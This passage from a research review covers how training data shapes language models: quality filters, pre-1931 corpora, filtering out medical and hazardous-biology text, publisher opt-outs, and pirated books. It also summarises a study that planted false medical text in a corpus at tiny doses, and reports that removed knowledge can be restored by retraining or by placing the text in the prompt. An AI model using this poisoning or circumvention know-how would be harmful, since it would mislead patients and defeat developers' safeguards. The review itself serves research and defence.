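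The DCLM quality classifier raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points on Falcon+CC and lowered it by 1.85 on DCLM-Baseline, a difference of 5.55 points. Comparing the two effects involves four training runs, so the standard deviation of the difference is twice that of a single run, or 2.42 points, and the 95% range is ±4.7. The difference is only slightly outside that range, but the filter's effect seems likely to depend on the corpus, as Yahia and colleagues conclude. A plausible reason is that DCLM-Baseline had already been through a similar quality filter, so the second pass had different material to choose from.

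### The filter with a clear effect

One change in the table is far larger than chance would likely produce. Keeping only the 3% of DCLM-Baseline pages that the FineWeb-Edu classifier scored highest for educational value lowered the CrowS-Pairs result from 59.15% to 52.00%, a drop of more than four standard deviations of the difference between two runs. Of three other recipes that filtered the same corpus with this classifier, two lowered the CrowS-Pairs result by about 4 points and one by half a point.

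These results don't establish that educational text makes models less prejudiced. The StereoSet score fell by only 1.95 points, which chance could explain. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational value, scored 57.19% on CrowS-Pairs, close to the average for all 25 recipes. A score near 50% can also have causes other than a lack of prejudice. For example, OLMo 2 1B, an earlier model from the Olmo family, scored 46% before any training. Perhaps strict educational filtering removes the casual, gossipy writing that these test sentences resemble. Training several models on a corpus with the same topics but a different style would help to settle this.

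Yahia and colleagues do have evidence that links the scores to particular word pairings in the corpus. For each test item, they counted how often the word for the group occurred within 40 words of the stereotyped term and of its opposite. They converted the counts into pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [ P(u, v) / (P(u) P(v)) ]

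If "old" appears near "forgetful" in a corpus four times as often as chance predicts, the pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI) is 2. After adjustment for word frequency and sentence length, the models tended to show stronger stereotyped preferences on items whose stereotyped pairings were stronger in the corpus. This correlation was absent at the start of training but consistently significant from step 2,000 onward for both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B.

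The preferences also formed early, with OLMo 2 1B's bias score rising most steeply in the first 7% of pretraining and changing little overall after that, including during post-training. This helps explain why modest changes to the training recipe have so little effect. Stereotyped word pairings are common in ordinary English, so removing Reddit leaves plenty of them in the web pages, books and news. Removing a source might have a different effect on answers about a contested claim that appears mainly in that source, but stereotype tests don't measure this.

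### Results that change with model size

Most of these experiments use models with around a billion parameters or fewer, and their results may not apply to larger models. Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) found in *The Magic Correlations* that a recipe's effect can change with model size. They trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures and tested them on 20 benchmarks. Each mixture combined one of three web corpora with code and reference text in different proportions.

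In the small models, a training mixture that raised scores on one benchmark often lowered scores on another that tested the same general ability, such as commonsense reasoning. In the larger models, these scores tended to rise together. A developer who chose a mixture by testing small models could therefore expect a trade-off that disappears in the larger ones.

Fan and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same instructions and checked whether the mixtures that scored best before fine-tuning still scored best afterwards. The correlation between accuracy before and after averaged 0.49 for the small models and 0.59 for the larger ones. For the small models, it was about −0.3 on two benchmarks. But with nine mixtures, a single correlation must exceed about 0.67 in size to be distinguishable from zero, so the averages are stronger evidence than the two negative correlations. A mixture's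 effect on factual accuracy therefore seems to survive fine-tuning only in part.

However, the models' confidence, meaning the probability they gave to the answer they chose, correlated more strongly across the two stages in the small models than in the larger ones. Fan and colleagues also report that strict educational filtering kept or improved accuracy on science questions but could make confidence a worse guide to whether an answer was right.

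The value of filtering itself may depend on size. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, looked for the best result a corpus can give if computing power is no obstacle. In symbols, they estimated

L*(D) = min over M and N of ℓ(A(D, M, N))

where D is the corpus, M the number of parameters, N the number of training steps, A the training procedure and ℓ the model's prediction error on held-out text. They took a random 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the text. Then they trained models of various sizes on each version, going through the text many times.

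For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, most of the filtered versions gave better results than the raw text however long the training ran. From 330 million parameters upward, the raw text eventually gave better results than all five filtered versions. This crossover came earlier as models got larger.

Mohri and colleagues then added two kinds of junk to the training data: documents made from 10,000 invented words, such as "htb" and "hqovl", and web pages with their words in random order. Both hurt the smallest model. In a 330-million-parameter model, the invented words did little harm, and most of the corpora with shuffled pages gave better results than the original corpus after about 11 billion tokens of training. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a shuffled sentence still carries some information. For example, "France" and "Paris" still occur together when the words of "The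 capital of France is Paris" are scrambled.

There are two reasons not to apply this directly to the models people use. First, the experiment tests what happens when text runs out. A training run of 11 billion tokens would go through the raw sample 16 times but through the strictest filtered version almost 800 times, so the filtered corpora offered much less variety. Second, Mohri and colleagues estimate that for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, leaving out the filter might start to help at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per training token, that is nearly a million times what the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model needed.

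More importantly for contested questions, their main measure was prediction error, and two models can predict text equally well but disagree about who started a war. A large model can also easily distinguish gibberish from normal writing, but it can't easily distinguish a fluent false claim from a true one. Mohri and colleagues accept that false text in the style of good text could do harm, and say only that they did not find large amounts of it in Common Crawl.

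### A corpus that ends in 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works up to then are out of copyright in the United States.

Levine and colleagues also trained what they call a modern twin of talkie, with the same architecture and the same amount of computing, on FineWeb, a corpus of recent web pages. Of existing comparisons, this one comes closest to swapping the full corpus while holding everything else fixed. The two models performed similarly on tests of language understanding and arithmetic, but talkie did much worse on tests of knowledge. When they removed the many questions about things that didn't exist in 1930, the gap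 shrank by roughly half.

Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest comes from differences in subject matter and from bad scanning. No one published digitally in 1930, so software had to convert images of every page in talkie's corpus into text. In a passage from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, this software turned "Emerald City" into "Emerald Cit4" followed by a string of symbols. In separate experiments, they found that models trained on machine-scanned old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer scanning systems based on language models make fewer mistakes, but they sometimes insert modern facts, which the corpus is meant to exclude.

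The twin models' training texts differ in period, subject and cleanliness. Researchers could remove the difference in cleanliness by adding artificial scanning errors to the web pages that one twin was trained on. If the knowledge gap then shrank further, scanning errors would account for that part of the gap.

A test built from old books gives the opposite result. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, wrote 866 questions whose correct answers come from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. They gave each model several possible answers and recorded which one it found most probable:

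| Type of question | talkie (base model) | Modern twin |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing text | 39.5% | 18.2% |
| Writing a passage to fit a given author or setting | 24.9% | 13.6% |
| Knowledge and inference | 44.0% | 34.1% |

Style accounts for some of this. Underwood and colleagues point out that a model trained on recent text may reject a long authentic answer because it sounds old-fashioned. This should affect knowledge questions less, since their answers tend to be shorter. With 234 questions in that row, the 95% range for the difference is about ±9 points, or somewhat less if the analysis accounts for both models having answered the same questions. A 10-point lead is therefore probably real, at least for these two training runs. Together with Levine and colleagues' results, it means that each twin answers questions better about the period its corpus covers, as expected.

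Style can distort the modern tests too. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on English text from 1700 to 1913, mostly from books in Harvard's library. From a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, they kept the scenes that would have made sense in an earlier century and had a language model rewrite some of them in period prose. For instance, "baking cookies" might become baking biscuits at the hearth.

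The rewriting lowered the score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, from 66.2% to 54.0%, but raised TypewriterLM's from 36.2% to 40.0%. If the new questions had only been harder or easier, both scores should have moved the same way. Unfamiliar wording therefore seems to explain part of the gap between old and new models, though talkie's score barely changed.

### Later facts in old corpora

Filtering a corpus by cutoff date is imperfect. Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to spot anachronisms and removed the documents it flagged, but their model still contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Such facts can enter a corpus through misdated files or modern introductions to old books.

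Luo and colleagues traced two leaks of later information into TypewriterLM, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Both came from serials that began before 1913 and continued for decades. The library catalogue dated every volume to the year its series began, so the later volumes passed the date check.

Leaks like these look rare. Luo and colleagues asked several models to explain historical events. By their looser standard, an answer was correct if it added true information about the event. The conversational version of talkie met this standard for 0.9% of events after its cutoff, and the better version of TypewriterLM for 0.6%. But for events before their cutoffs, the rates were only 53.3% and 20.3%. A model that recalls little of its training data will also reveal little leaked information, so a low leakage rate partly reflects poor recall.

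Leaked values are harder to detect than leaked facts. If a model meant to learn only from older text mentions the United Nations, later text has clearly leaked into its training data. But an unusually modern answer about divorce might come from a stray document written in 1965 or from a progressive author writing in 1910. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't detect leaked values.

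### A modern judge for an old model

Levine and colleagues had to post-train talkie to make it hold a conversation. The usual examples of chatbot conversations would have introduced modern facts and manners, so the researchers began with etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, encyclopedias and collections of fables. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate talkie's responses and trained talkie toward the higher-rated ones, which raised its average score for following instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A last round of training used conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

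Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this process shapes the model's behaviour in anachronistic ways. An earlier, smaller version answered in bulleted lists afterward. If Claude also preferred responses that sounded kinder or more balanced, talkie's opinions could have shifted toward present-day views, and the finished model's answers would then show less of the effect of its corpus.

Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM. They allowed a response into the post-training data only if its words, apart from a short list of function words such as "the" and "this", came from a specific old document. Modern models still wrote some of the questions and helped choose which examples to keep.

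Post-training also affects how much an old model appears to have learned, and it can raise or lower the score depending on the test. When Luo and colleagues asked for an event's year along with an explanation, the base version of talkie succeeded for 2.9% of the events before its cutoff and the conversational version for 34.5%. When Underwood and colleagues scored the answer the model rated most probable, the same post-training lowered accuracy on knowledge and inference questions from 44.0% to 25.1%. That drop is almost twice the gap between talkie and its twin. A base model may have learned a fact and still not answer the question, so neither test alone fairly measures what it learned from the corpus.

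### Old disagreements

An old corpus contains more than one side of an argument. One question used by Underwood and colleagues is how central Thomas Babington Macaulay, a British politician, was to the beginnings of Western education in India. In 1882, a commission of the British colonial government wrote that Macaulay's advocacy had been decisive. The Indian historian Baman Das Basu wrote in 1922 that Indians had taken the lead and had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay's famous memorandum. Both texts predate 1931, so a 1931 cutoff does not determine which view a model will give.

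The framing of a question strongly affects a model's answers. Underwood and colleagues introduce each question with a description of the kind of writer the model should answer as. When they shuffled these descriptions so that they no longer matched the questions, GPT-5.4's score for writing suitable passages fell from 68.0 to 54.3. Given the right description, the best modern models do much better at this task than talkie. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4 on a scale where authentic period answers average 90, while the conversational version of talkie scored 32.9. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored lower than talkie, at 26.0.

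GPT-6 Astra is far more capable than talkie, so this is weak evidence about the two corpora, but it shows that a model trained on modern text can produce convincing old opinions on request. An old corpus is more likely to change the opinion a model gives when nobody specifies a point of view.

### Twelve moral questions

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, collected opinions of this kind from talkie and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They were studying whether contact with a model from 1930 changes how people today see the past, and needed a fixed set of moral judgments from each model for participants to guess.

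They drew on two pools of survey questions. One held about 420 wordings, many from old Gallup polls. The other held 44 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, selected because public opinion on them had changed a great deal. After screening out questions that were factual or made no sense in 1930, they chose 12. The subjects include contraception, the death penalty, interracial marriage, abortion, spanking, married women's paid work and police permits for guns.

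Yakura and colleagues turned each question into an unfinished sentence. A Gallup question from 1936, for example, became one that starts "A married woman taking a paying job" and stops before the judgment. They first asked the model to complete the sentence with a one-word judgment, then inserted that word and asked in a second request for a reason of at most twelve words. They did this 25 times per sentence with random sampling and once with the most probable output. Then they read the results and picked one coherent answer to represent the model, favoring the side it took most often.

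The two models gave opposite answers to 10 of the 12 questions. For instance, Talkie answered that spanking was justifiable and that interracial marriages were unsuccessful.

The choice of questions inflates the figure of ten out of 12. Yakura and colleagues wanted contested subjects, and they included some questions because opinion on them had changed so much. They warn that the result is not an estimate for moral questions in general. A set that included lying, theft and cruelty would presumably show more agreement.

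The format also produced some of the contrast. In 94 of 300 attempts, GPT-5.5 judged the question itself instead of taking a position on it, so Yakura and colleagues restricted it to two options. A user who asked GPT-5.5 about these subjects would often have received a more evasive answer. On euthanasia and spanking, the sampled answers went both ways, and choosing one to represent the model hides this split.

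Talkie's answers also don't closely follow what people believed at the time, as far as anyone can check. Yakura and colleagues compared them with the oldest available polls on the eight Gallup questions and found the same majority view on five, while flipping a coin would match four on average. The polls are an imperfect standard because they were taken after talkie's cutoff, some of them decades after. The corpus is also an imperfect record of what people believed, since it represents those who could write, publish and have their work preserved.

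GPT-5.5 and talkie give different answers about morality in 1930 and now. The hardest problem is determining how much of the difference comes from their training text. Yakura and colleagues write that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff. GPT-5.5 and talkie also differ in capability, style, answer length, post-training and willingness to take a side. Any of these could affect a moral verdict, and post-training probably does.

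Yakura and colleagues suggest using talkie's modern twin instead, which would remove the difference in size and architecture. The twin would need the same post-training as talkie, with the same etiquette manuals and judge. Alternatively, researchers could compare the probabilities the two base models assign to opposite verdicts. Even then, the scanning errors and the different mix of subjects would remain.

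A series of models with staggered cutoffs would get closer to isolating the effect of the cutoff date, and Yakura and colleagues also propose this. Göttlich and colleagues built a similar series in 2025, Ranke-4B, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Models with neighbouring cutoffs should share most of their text and have similar scanning problems. If their answers on women's work or the death penalty shifted steadily from one cutoff to the next, the added years of text would be a much more likely cause than they are for the gap between talkie and GPT-5.5.

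## Removing facts from the training text, or replacing them with false ones

A cutoff date removes text on thousands of subjects at once. Removing only one subject makes it easier to tell what caused a change in the answers. When asked about the missing subject, the model might decline, guess, or give a confident wrong answer. Rathi and Radford, who developed the token filter described earlier, mostly got confident wrong answers.

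### Taking medicine out

Rathi and Radford's real concern is dangerous knowledge, but the models they could afford to train pick up too little of it to measure. They used medicine as a stand-in. Their definition covered symptoms, diagnoses, treatments, drugs and the biology of disease, and left out psychiatry, public health and pregnancy. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, the collection of educational web pages, with no filter or with one of three:

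- Document filtering drops every page that a classifier labels as medical.
- Token masking leaves medical tokens on the page, so the model can read them as context, but skips them when adjusting the weights.
- Token removal also skips them, and replaces each one with a placeholder so that the model never reads it.

Rathi and Radford expected the token methods to work better because medical text is scattered across documents. Their classifier found at least one medical token in about 77% of documents, but medical tokens made up more than 10% of the total in only 37%. The document filter flagged 18% of documents, and only half the tokens in those were medical. It therefore removed a lot of non-medical text and still missed many passing mentions of illness.

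They measured the effect by how much computing the filter wasted:

Slowdown = C(filtered) / C(unfiltered)

The slowdown is C(filtered) divided by C(unfiltered), where C(filtered) is the computing used to train the filtered model and C(unfiltered) is the computing an ordinary model needs to predict medical text equally well. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for token removal. Both increased with model size.

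These numbers can be converted into model sizes because Rathi and Radford trained larger models on proportionally more text, so computing grew roughly with the square of the parameter count. By that rule, the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model with 22 million parameters. The one trained with document filtering did about as well as an ordinary model with 330 million.

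Anyone with the weights and a pile of medical papers can train the model further to restore the knowledge, and despite the slowdown, this doesn't necessarily take 7,000 times the computing. Rathi and Radford did this to compare their filters with "unlearning", a method that tries to erase a subject from a finished model. At the largest size, the model with token removal needed 13 times as much medical text as the unlearned model to catch up with the unfiltered one.

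On two medical exams, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored near chance. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, which is close to medicine, but had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities. The drop in medicine therefore didn't come merely from training on less text. In a separate test with 521-million-parameter models, Rathi and Radford varied the share of tokens they filtered from 3% to 50%. When token filtering and document filtering lowered performance in medicine equally, token filtering lowered performance in biology less.

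The filter also has to run from the start of training. In models of up to 521 million parameters, turning it on 40% of the way through made it roughly ten times less effective.

### Wrong answers in a confident tone

To test the largest models as users would encounter them, Rathi and Radford trained them on 460,000 example conversations and asked them health questions that people often type into search engines. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4, rated the answers. Models with token filtering gave correct answers far less often than the unfiltered model; the paper reports a tenfold drop in one place and a drop of up to twentyfold in another. Document filtering caused a smaller drop.

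The paper prints answers to five randomly chosen questions. Three of them show what the models put in place of the missing knowledge:

| Question | Unfiltered | Documents filtered | Tokens masked | Tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do adults usually get botulism? | Contaminated food | Food poisoning, with the wrong bacteria | Bullying, peer pressure and social media | Cells dividing into larger cells |
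| How does a cold differ from Covid? | Symptoms and how long they last | A cold occurs below 40°F, Covid below 70°F | Covid goes with temperatures below 0°C | Both are a lack of heat |
| Can diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, be corrected? | Yes, by laser surgery or injections | It is a rare form of diabetes | Diabetes improves with diet and exercise | Therapy should show empathy |

None of the 15 sample answers from filtered models contains "I don't know" or an equivalent. Many seem to draw on related text that remained in the corpus. The models confuse a cold with low temperature, and the eye patient gets advice like a psychotherapist's, perhaps because the filter left in text on mental health. The answers from models trained with document filtering are the most misleading because they sound like medicine. One is mostly right about lung cancer, listing chemotherapy, radiation and surgery.

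The confident tone probably comes from the conversation training, in which nearly every question gets a helpful reply, but developers can train for other responses. Rathi and Radford trained the same models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, repeating the training with three random seeds. On new health questions, the model with token removal refused about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it did not refuse other questions notably more often. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

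The proposed explanation is that refusal only requires the model to distinguish familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. Consistent with this, small models trained with token filtering had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could probably teach such a model to refuse questions about a whole subject missing from its training data, but not questions about only selected parts of that subject.

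Rathi and Radford didn't test history or politics. If the same thing happens there, a model trained without any text on a particular war would describe it anyway, using details that fit other wars.

### A narrower removal in larger models

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran a similar comparison with models of 6.9 billion parameters. They removed text about a narrow area of biology that could help someone do serious harm. Their first filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list typical of the subject, and more than 90% of documents passed. A small classifier could then review the flagged documents and return the harmless ones to the training data.

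They trained two filtered versions. Both dropped every flagged document from pretraining, which removed 8.42% of the total. The "strong" filter also dropped every flagged document from midtraining, which removed 9.36%. The "weak" filter used the classifier in midtraining and removed only 4.96%, filling the gap with flagged documents that the classifier had approved. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered ones went through their remaining text slightly more than once.

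Measuring what the models had failed to learn took some care, because a model could score nearly as well on the standard test for this subject by picking the longest answers as by learning biology. The test has four options per question, so random guessing should give 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option gives 46%. They had trained their unfiltered model until it reached about 50%.

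They therefore made two stricter versions of the test. The first drops the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. The second scores each option separately and checks which one the model assigns the highest probability. On the second, the filtered models scored at about chance. On the first, they did worse than the unfiltered model, but the gap was smaller.

According to the summary of *Deep Ignorance* by EleutherAI, which led the project, the weak filter caused no notable loss of general knowledge. The strong filter slightly lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of school and professional subjects. The group had expected more damage from removing around a tenth of the data, and concluded that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much.

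O'Brien and colleagues also trained the finished models on up to 300 million tokens about the missing subject, in as many as 10,000 steps. Every model improved, but the filtered ones still scored lower than the unfiltered one. Safeguards that the researchers had added to a finished model broke down much sooner, and even training on unrelated Wikipedia text undid them. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' original training text. More text would presumably close the gap, and EleutherAI says it doesn't expect filtering to withstand unlimited retraining.

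Supplying the missing information in the prompt also got around the filter, with much less effort. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of scientific papers. The filtered models scored near chance on the questions alone, but came close to the unfiltered model when the prompt included the abstract. A chatbot with web search could therefore answer questions on a subject that its developer had removed from the training data, and auditors who left search on would miss the removal.

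These models weren't trained for conversation, and the tests were all multiple choice, so the experiment can't show whether the larger models would also have invented answers.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering seems to work for this subject, but often gives disappointing results for toxic text, because precise facts come from a small set of documents that a filter can catch, whereas a tendency such as rudeness can be learned from almost anywhere. Answers to a contested political question involve both facts and tendencies. Nobody has tested this directly, but removing reports of a massacre might leave a model unable to name the date or place without much changing its general tendency to favor one side, which it could learn from thousands of other pages.

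### When publishers opt out

Developers lose a single source more often than all the text on a subject, and the effect should depend on how many other pages contain the same facts. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the more often a fact appears in the corpus, the more likely the model is to recall it, and that this pattern emerges early in training. Frequent facts might simply be easier to learn, so the correlation doesn't prove that frequency is the cause. An older experiment, described in the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023), provides more direct evidence. Kandpal and colleagues removed the documents relevant to particular questions and retrained the model, and its performance on those facts fell.

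Websites that block AI companies' crawlers through a file called robots.txt cause the largest ongoing loss of sources. The blocks apply only from the day a site adopts them, so older copies of its pages remain in Common Crawl. Some developers now apply the blocks to those copies as well. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open multilingual model, describes this practice, which removed more tokens from the model's English data than from the rest.

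Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured the effect of removing sites that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025. They trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu and another on the same corpus without those sites, each on 100 billion tokens. The filter removed 8% of the corpus's tokens, and news, science and health sites were affected most.

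Across ten general benchmarks, the unfiltered model averaged 42.5 and the filtered one 42.8. The filtered model's lead comes entirely from one benchmark, where it scored 5.3 points higher. On the other nine, the unfiltered model led by an average of 0.3 points, and neither average difference is large enough to matter.

Also removing 1,158 news publishers from the filtered corpus, about another 4% of tokens, hardly changed the average scores. Scores did not drop either on questions about political claims, taken from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, or on questions about facts that change over time, although news stories should help with both.

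One reason is that other sites republish news articles. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues searched for documents that shared a run of 50 consecutive words or word pieces with a *New York Times* article. These made up 0.354% of the original corpus and 0.267% of the filtered one, so removing the newspaper's website removed only about a quarter of them. The experiment therefore shows what happens when publishers withdraw their sites, but is much weaker evidence about a corpus with no news in it.

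But the filtered model did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on claims that someone had altered to mislead. Restoring the blocked medical sites late in training raised the scores of a model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens on two tests of medical and scientific knowledge, from 61.4 to 63.0 and from 44.5 to 46.9. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, one of these scores rose slightly and the other fell.

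The evidence on individual news facts is weaker than Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues suggest. They wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about details from *New York Times* articles:

| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 28.9% |
| Without sites that opted out | 27.5% |
| Without those sites or any listed news publisher | 27.3% |
| Without opted-out sites, then unfiltered text for the last tenth | 26.9% |
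| Without opted-out sites, then their news restored for the last tenth | 28.0% |

They interpret this as a loss of specific knowledge. But with 1,000 questions, the 95% range for the difference between two scores near 28% is almost ±4 points, or somewhat less with a paired comparison, excluding variation between training runs. Restoring all the blocked sites also produced the lowest score in the table. A real loss is plausible, but models this small have learned so few of the answers that the test can hardly detect it.

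Removing a publisher from the training data should most affect answers about rare facts, but some benchmarks leave these facts out. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned-up version of a popular test of factual recall, dropped every question whose reference pages came from publishers that had restricted AI use. This cut the test by 30.4%, from 2,664 questions to 1,855. The paper explains that the answers to such niche questions may exist on only a few websites. Dropping them respects the publishers' restrictions, but it also removes many of the questions that could have shown the effect of excluding those publishers from training.

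### Pirated books as a natural experiment

All the models discussed so far are small by commercial standards. In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) looked in commercial models for the effect of one source, Books3, a collection of about 196,000 pirated books that a programmer compiled to train language models. They tested the models on 12,916 books, 6,349 of them from Books3.

The researchers took up to 100 short passages from each book, each containing one name, then hid the name and asked the model to fill it in. For example, a passage from *The Lightning Thief* describes someone pulling his feet up onto a branch, and the missing name is Grover. The passages give few clues, so a correct answer usually means that the model was trained on the text.

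Popular books are more likely to be pirated and also more likely to be quoted on the web, so comparing books inside and outside Books3 would be misleading. Jia and Nagaraj used the year of publication to get around this. Books3 contains many books from the early 2010s and few from after 2018, apparently because of when the underlying pirate library was most active. A book from 2018 was much more likely to be included than one from 2022, for reasons that had little to do with the book. They used each year's share of the collection as an instrumental variable, which means they used it to predict whether a book was in Books3, then checked whether those predictions also predicted accuracy.

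| Model | Average accuracy | Estimated effect of Books3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | +2.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 11% | +2.3 points |
| Llama 70B | 15% | +1.3 points |
| Gemini | 16% | +1.1 points |
| Claude | 14% | +1.0 points |
| Llama 8B | 4% | +0.1 points (not significant) |

For the two GPT models, this is an improvement of more than a fifth over their average. The effect was larger for obscure books than for well-known ones, which makes sense if summaries, reviews and quotations can substitute for a famous book. The estimate was negative for the most popular books, which Jia and Nagaraj call puzzling.

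The method works only if a book's year of publication affects the answers only through Books3. Jia and Nagaraj see no reason why the year would affect them in other ways once they control for popularity, and those controls changed their estimates little. I expect it does, though, because a book from 2022 had less time than one from 2018 to be quoted, reviewed or pirated elsewhere before the models were trained.

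Other pirate libraries may have a similar pattern of years, and if so, the estimate would include their effect. Jia and Nagaraj describe only Llama as confirmed to have trained on Books3, but the GPT models show the largest effects.

Sag makes a different objection in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, which is that Jia and Nagaraj call their measure "performance", but filling in a hidden name tests memorization and shows almost nothing about whether a model summarizes or reasons better. This is a fair criticism of their title, but a memory test is the right kind of test for the narrower question of whether a source leaves traces in a large model's answers. The pattern across obscure and famous books also fits the other evidence on frequency.

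### Small doses of false medicine

Adding false text, unlike removing text, gives the model something specific to repeat. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, planted false medical information in The Pile, a widely used open corpus, targeting some medical terms and keeping others as controls. AHRQ PSNet (2025), a US patient-safety site, summarizes the study as showing that even a small amount of misinformation in the corpus can produce a model that could endanger patients.

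AMPLYFI's company blog post *Data Poisoning the Silent Threat to Medical Market Intelligence and LLMs* (2025) gives the amount of poisoned text as 0.001% of the training data, or one token in 100,000. Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up 40 times that share of the Olmo 3 mix.

Such a small amount of false text can matter because it competes only with other text on the same subject. Of the medical terms in The Pile, common ones such as those for depression and stroke appear most often, while the names of specific drugs are among the rarest. If a corpus of a billion pages has only 200 about a certain drug, an attacker who adds 300 false pages about it supplies most of the training text on that drug.

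Ordinary benchmarks are badly suited to detecting poisoned training data. *Data Poisoning a Threat to Medical LLMs*, a trade-press account of the study, calls for checks beyond these benchmarks. If 10 questions in a 1,000-question medical exam concern the poisoned topics, a model that gets all 10 wrong loses at most one percentage point, which is easily mistaken for noise. Alber and colleagues propose comparing a model's statements with a database of established medical relationships instead. Stable averages in the opt-out experiment could likewise hide losses on a few narrow topics.

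### When the training text contradicts itself

A corpus usually contains several incompatible claims about a contested question. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) studied which one a model favors by training small models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in some corpora and followed one consistent false rule in others.

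Many earlier studies compared the correct answer with a single wrong one. Krestnikov explains why this is misleading. Suppose half the pages in a corpus give the right date for a battle, and the other half are split evenly among ten wrong dates. A model that merely copies these frequencies gives the right date a probability of 50% and each wrong date 5%. The right date wins every comparison, although the model has no preference for truth. Krestnikov therefore added up all the wrong answers that the error generator could produce:

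Share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ)]

When each problem has one correct and one wrong solution, a model that only copies frequencies scores 50%. Models with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% when trained with random errors, so they somewhat favoured the correct answer. Those trained with a consistent false rule showed no preference for the correct answer, scoring 48.8%, or 49.3% when the competing answers were equally long.

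Even when random errors outnumbered correct solutions, the models were right more often than if they had copied the frequencies in the corpus. With two random errors for each correct solution, they scored 44.9%, compared with 33.3% for copying. With four, they scored 36.1%, compared with 20%. But when the errors followed one rule and false solutions were the majority, the models usually preferred the false answer. They did so in 72% of comparisons when false solutions made up 60% of the corpus, and in 90% when they made up 80%.

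The difference also appears in the answers that models write. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of new problems, while those trained with the consistent rule solved 35.5%. Part of that gap arises because random errors are spread across different wrong answers, so a program that always outputs the most probable answer may pick the correct one even if the wrong ones are more probable in total.

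An earlier version of Krestnikov's paper argued that models prefer whichever set of answers has the shorter description, and that true answers usually do. The current version withdraws that argument because better controls undermined it. The deciding factor now seems to be whether the model can predict the error. In models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct share was about 55% to 57% when the errors were random, but 43% to 45% when a digit in the problem determined which error appeared. Krestnikov cautions that the lower figure may partly reflect less confidence in the correct answer. In one exception, models preferred the true answers to those produced by a consistent false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem.

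Mathematics is unusual because its correct answers follow rules that a model can learn, so Krestnikov tested ordinary prose by altering 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. He swapped names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an even mix of original and altered text preferred the true paragraph in only 46% to 49% of comparisons, slightly below chance. The test had no good control for length, and the altered paragraphs were longer, but the results give no sign that the models favoured the real geography.

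The source of a claim can matter as well as its frequency. *Formality is Favored* (2024) found that models trained on conflicting claims tend to adopt the version written in a formal style, such as that of a newspaper or a scientific report. The researchers suggest that models learn to give text in these styles more weight because it usually agrees with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they invented source labels and varied how often the text under each label agreed with other text.

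If that explanation is right, a propaganda outlet that writes like a news agency and is mostly accurate on sport and weather would influence a model's answers about a disputed war more than an angry forum would. The outlet would also have an advantage because it repeats one version of events, while its critics may offer several.

The order in which a model reads conflicting claims may also affect its answers, but these experiments provide little evidence about this. Rathi and Radford's late-starting filter shows that models retain knowledge from text in the first 40% of training. It doesn't show which claim a model would repeat if the early and late text conflicted.

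## Changing what the training text says about AI

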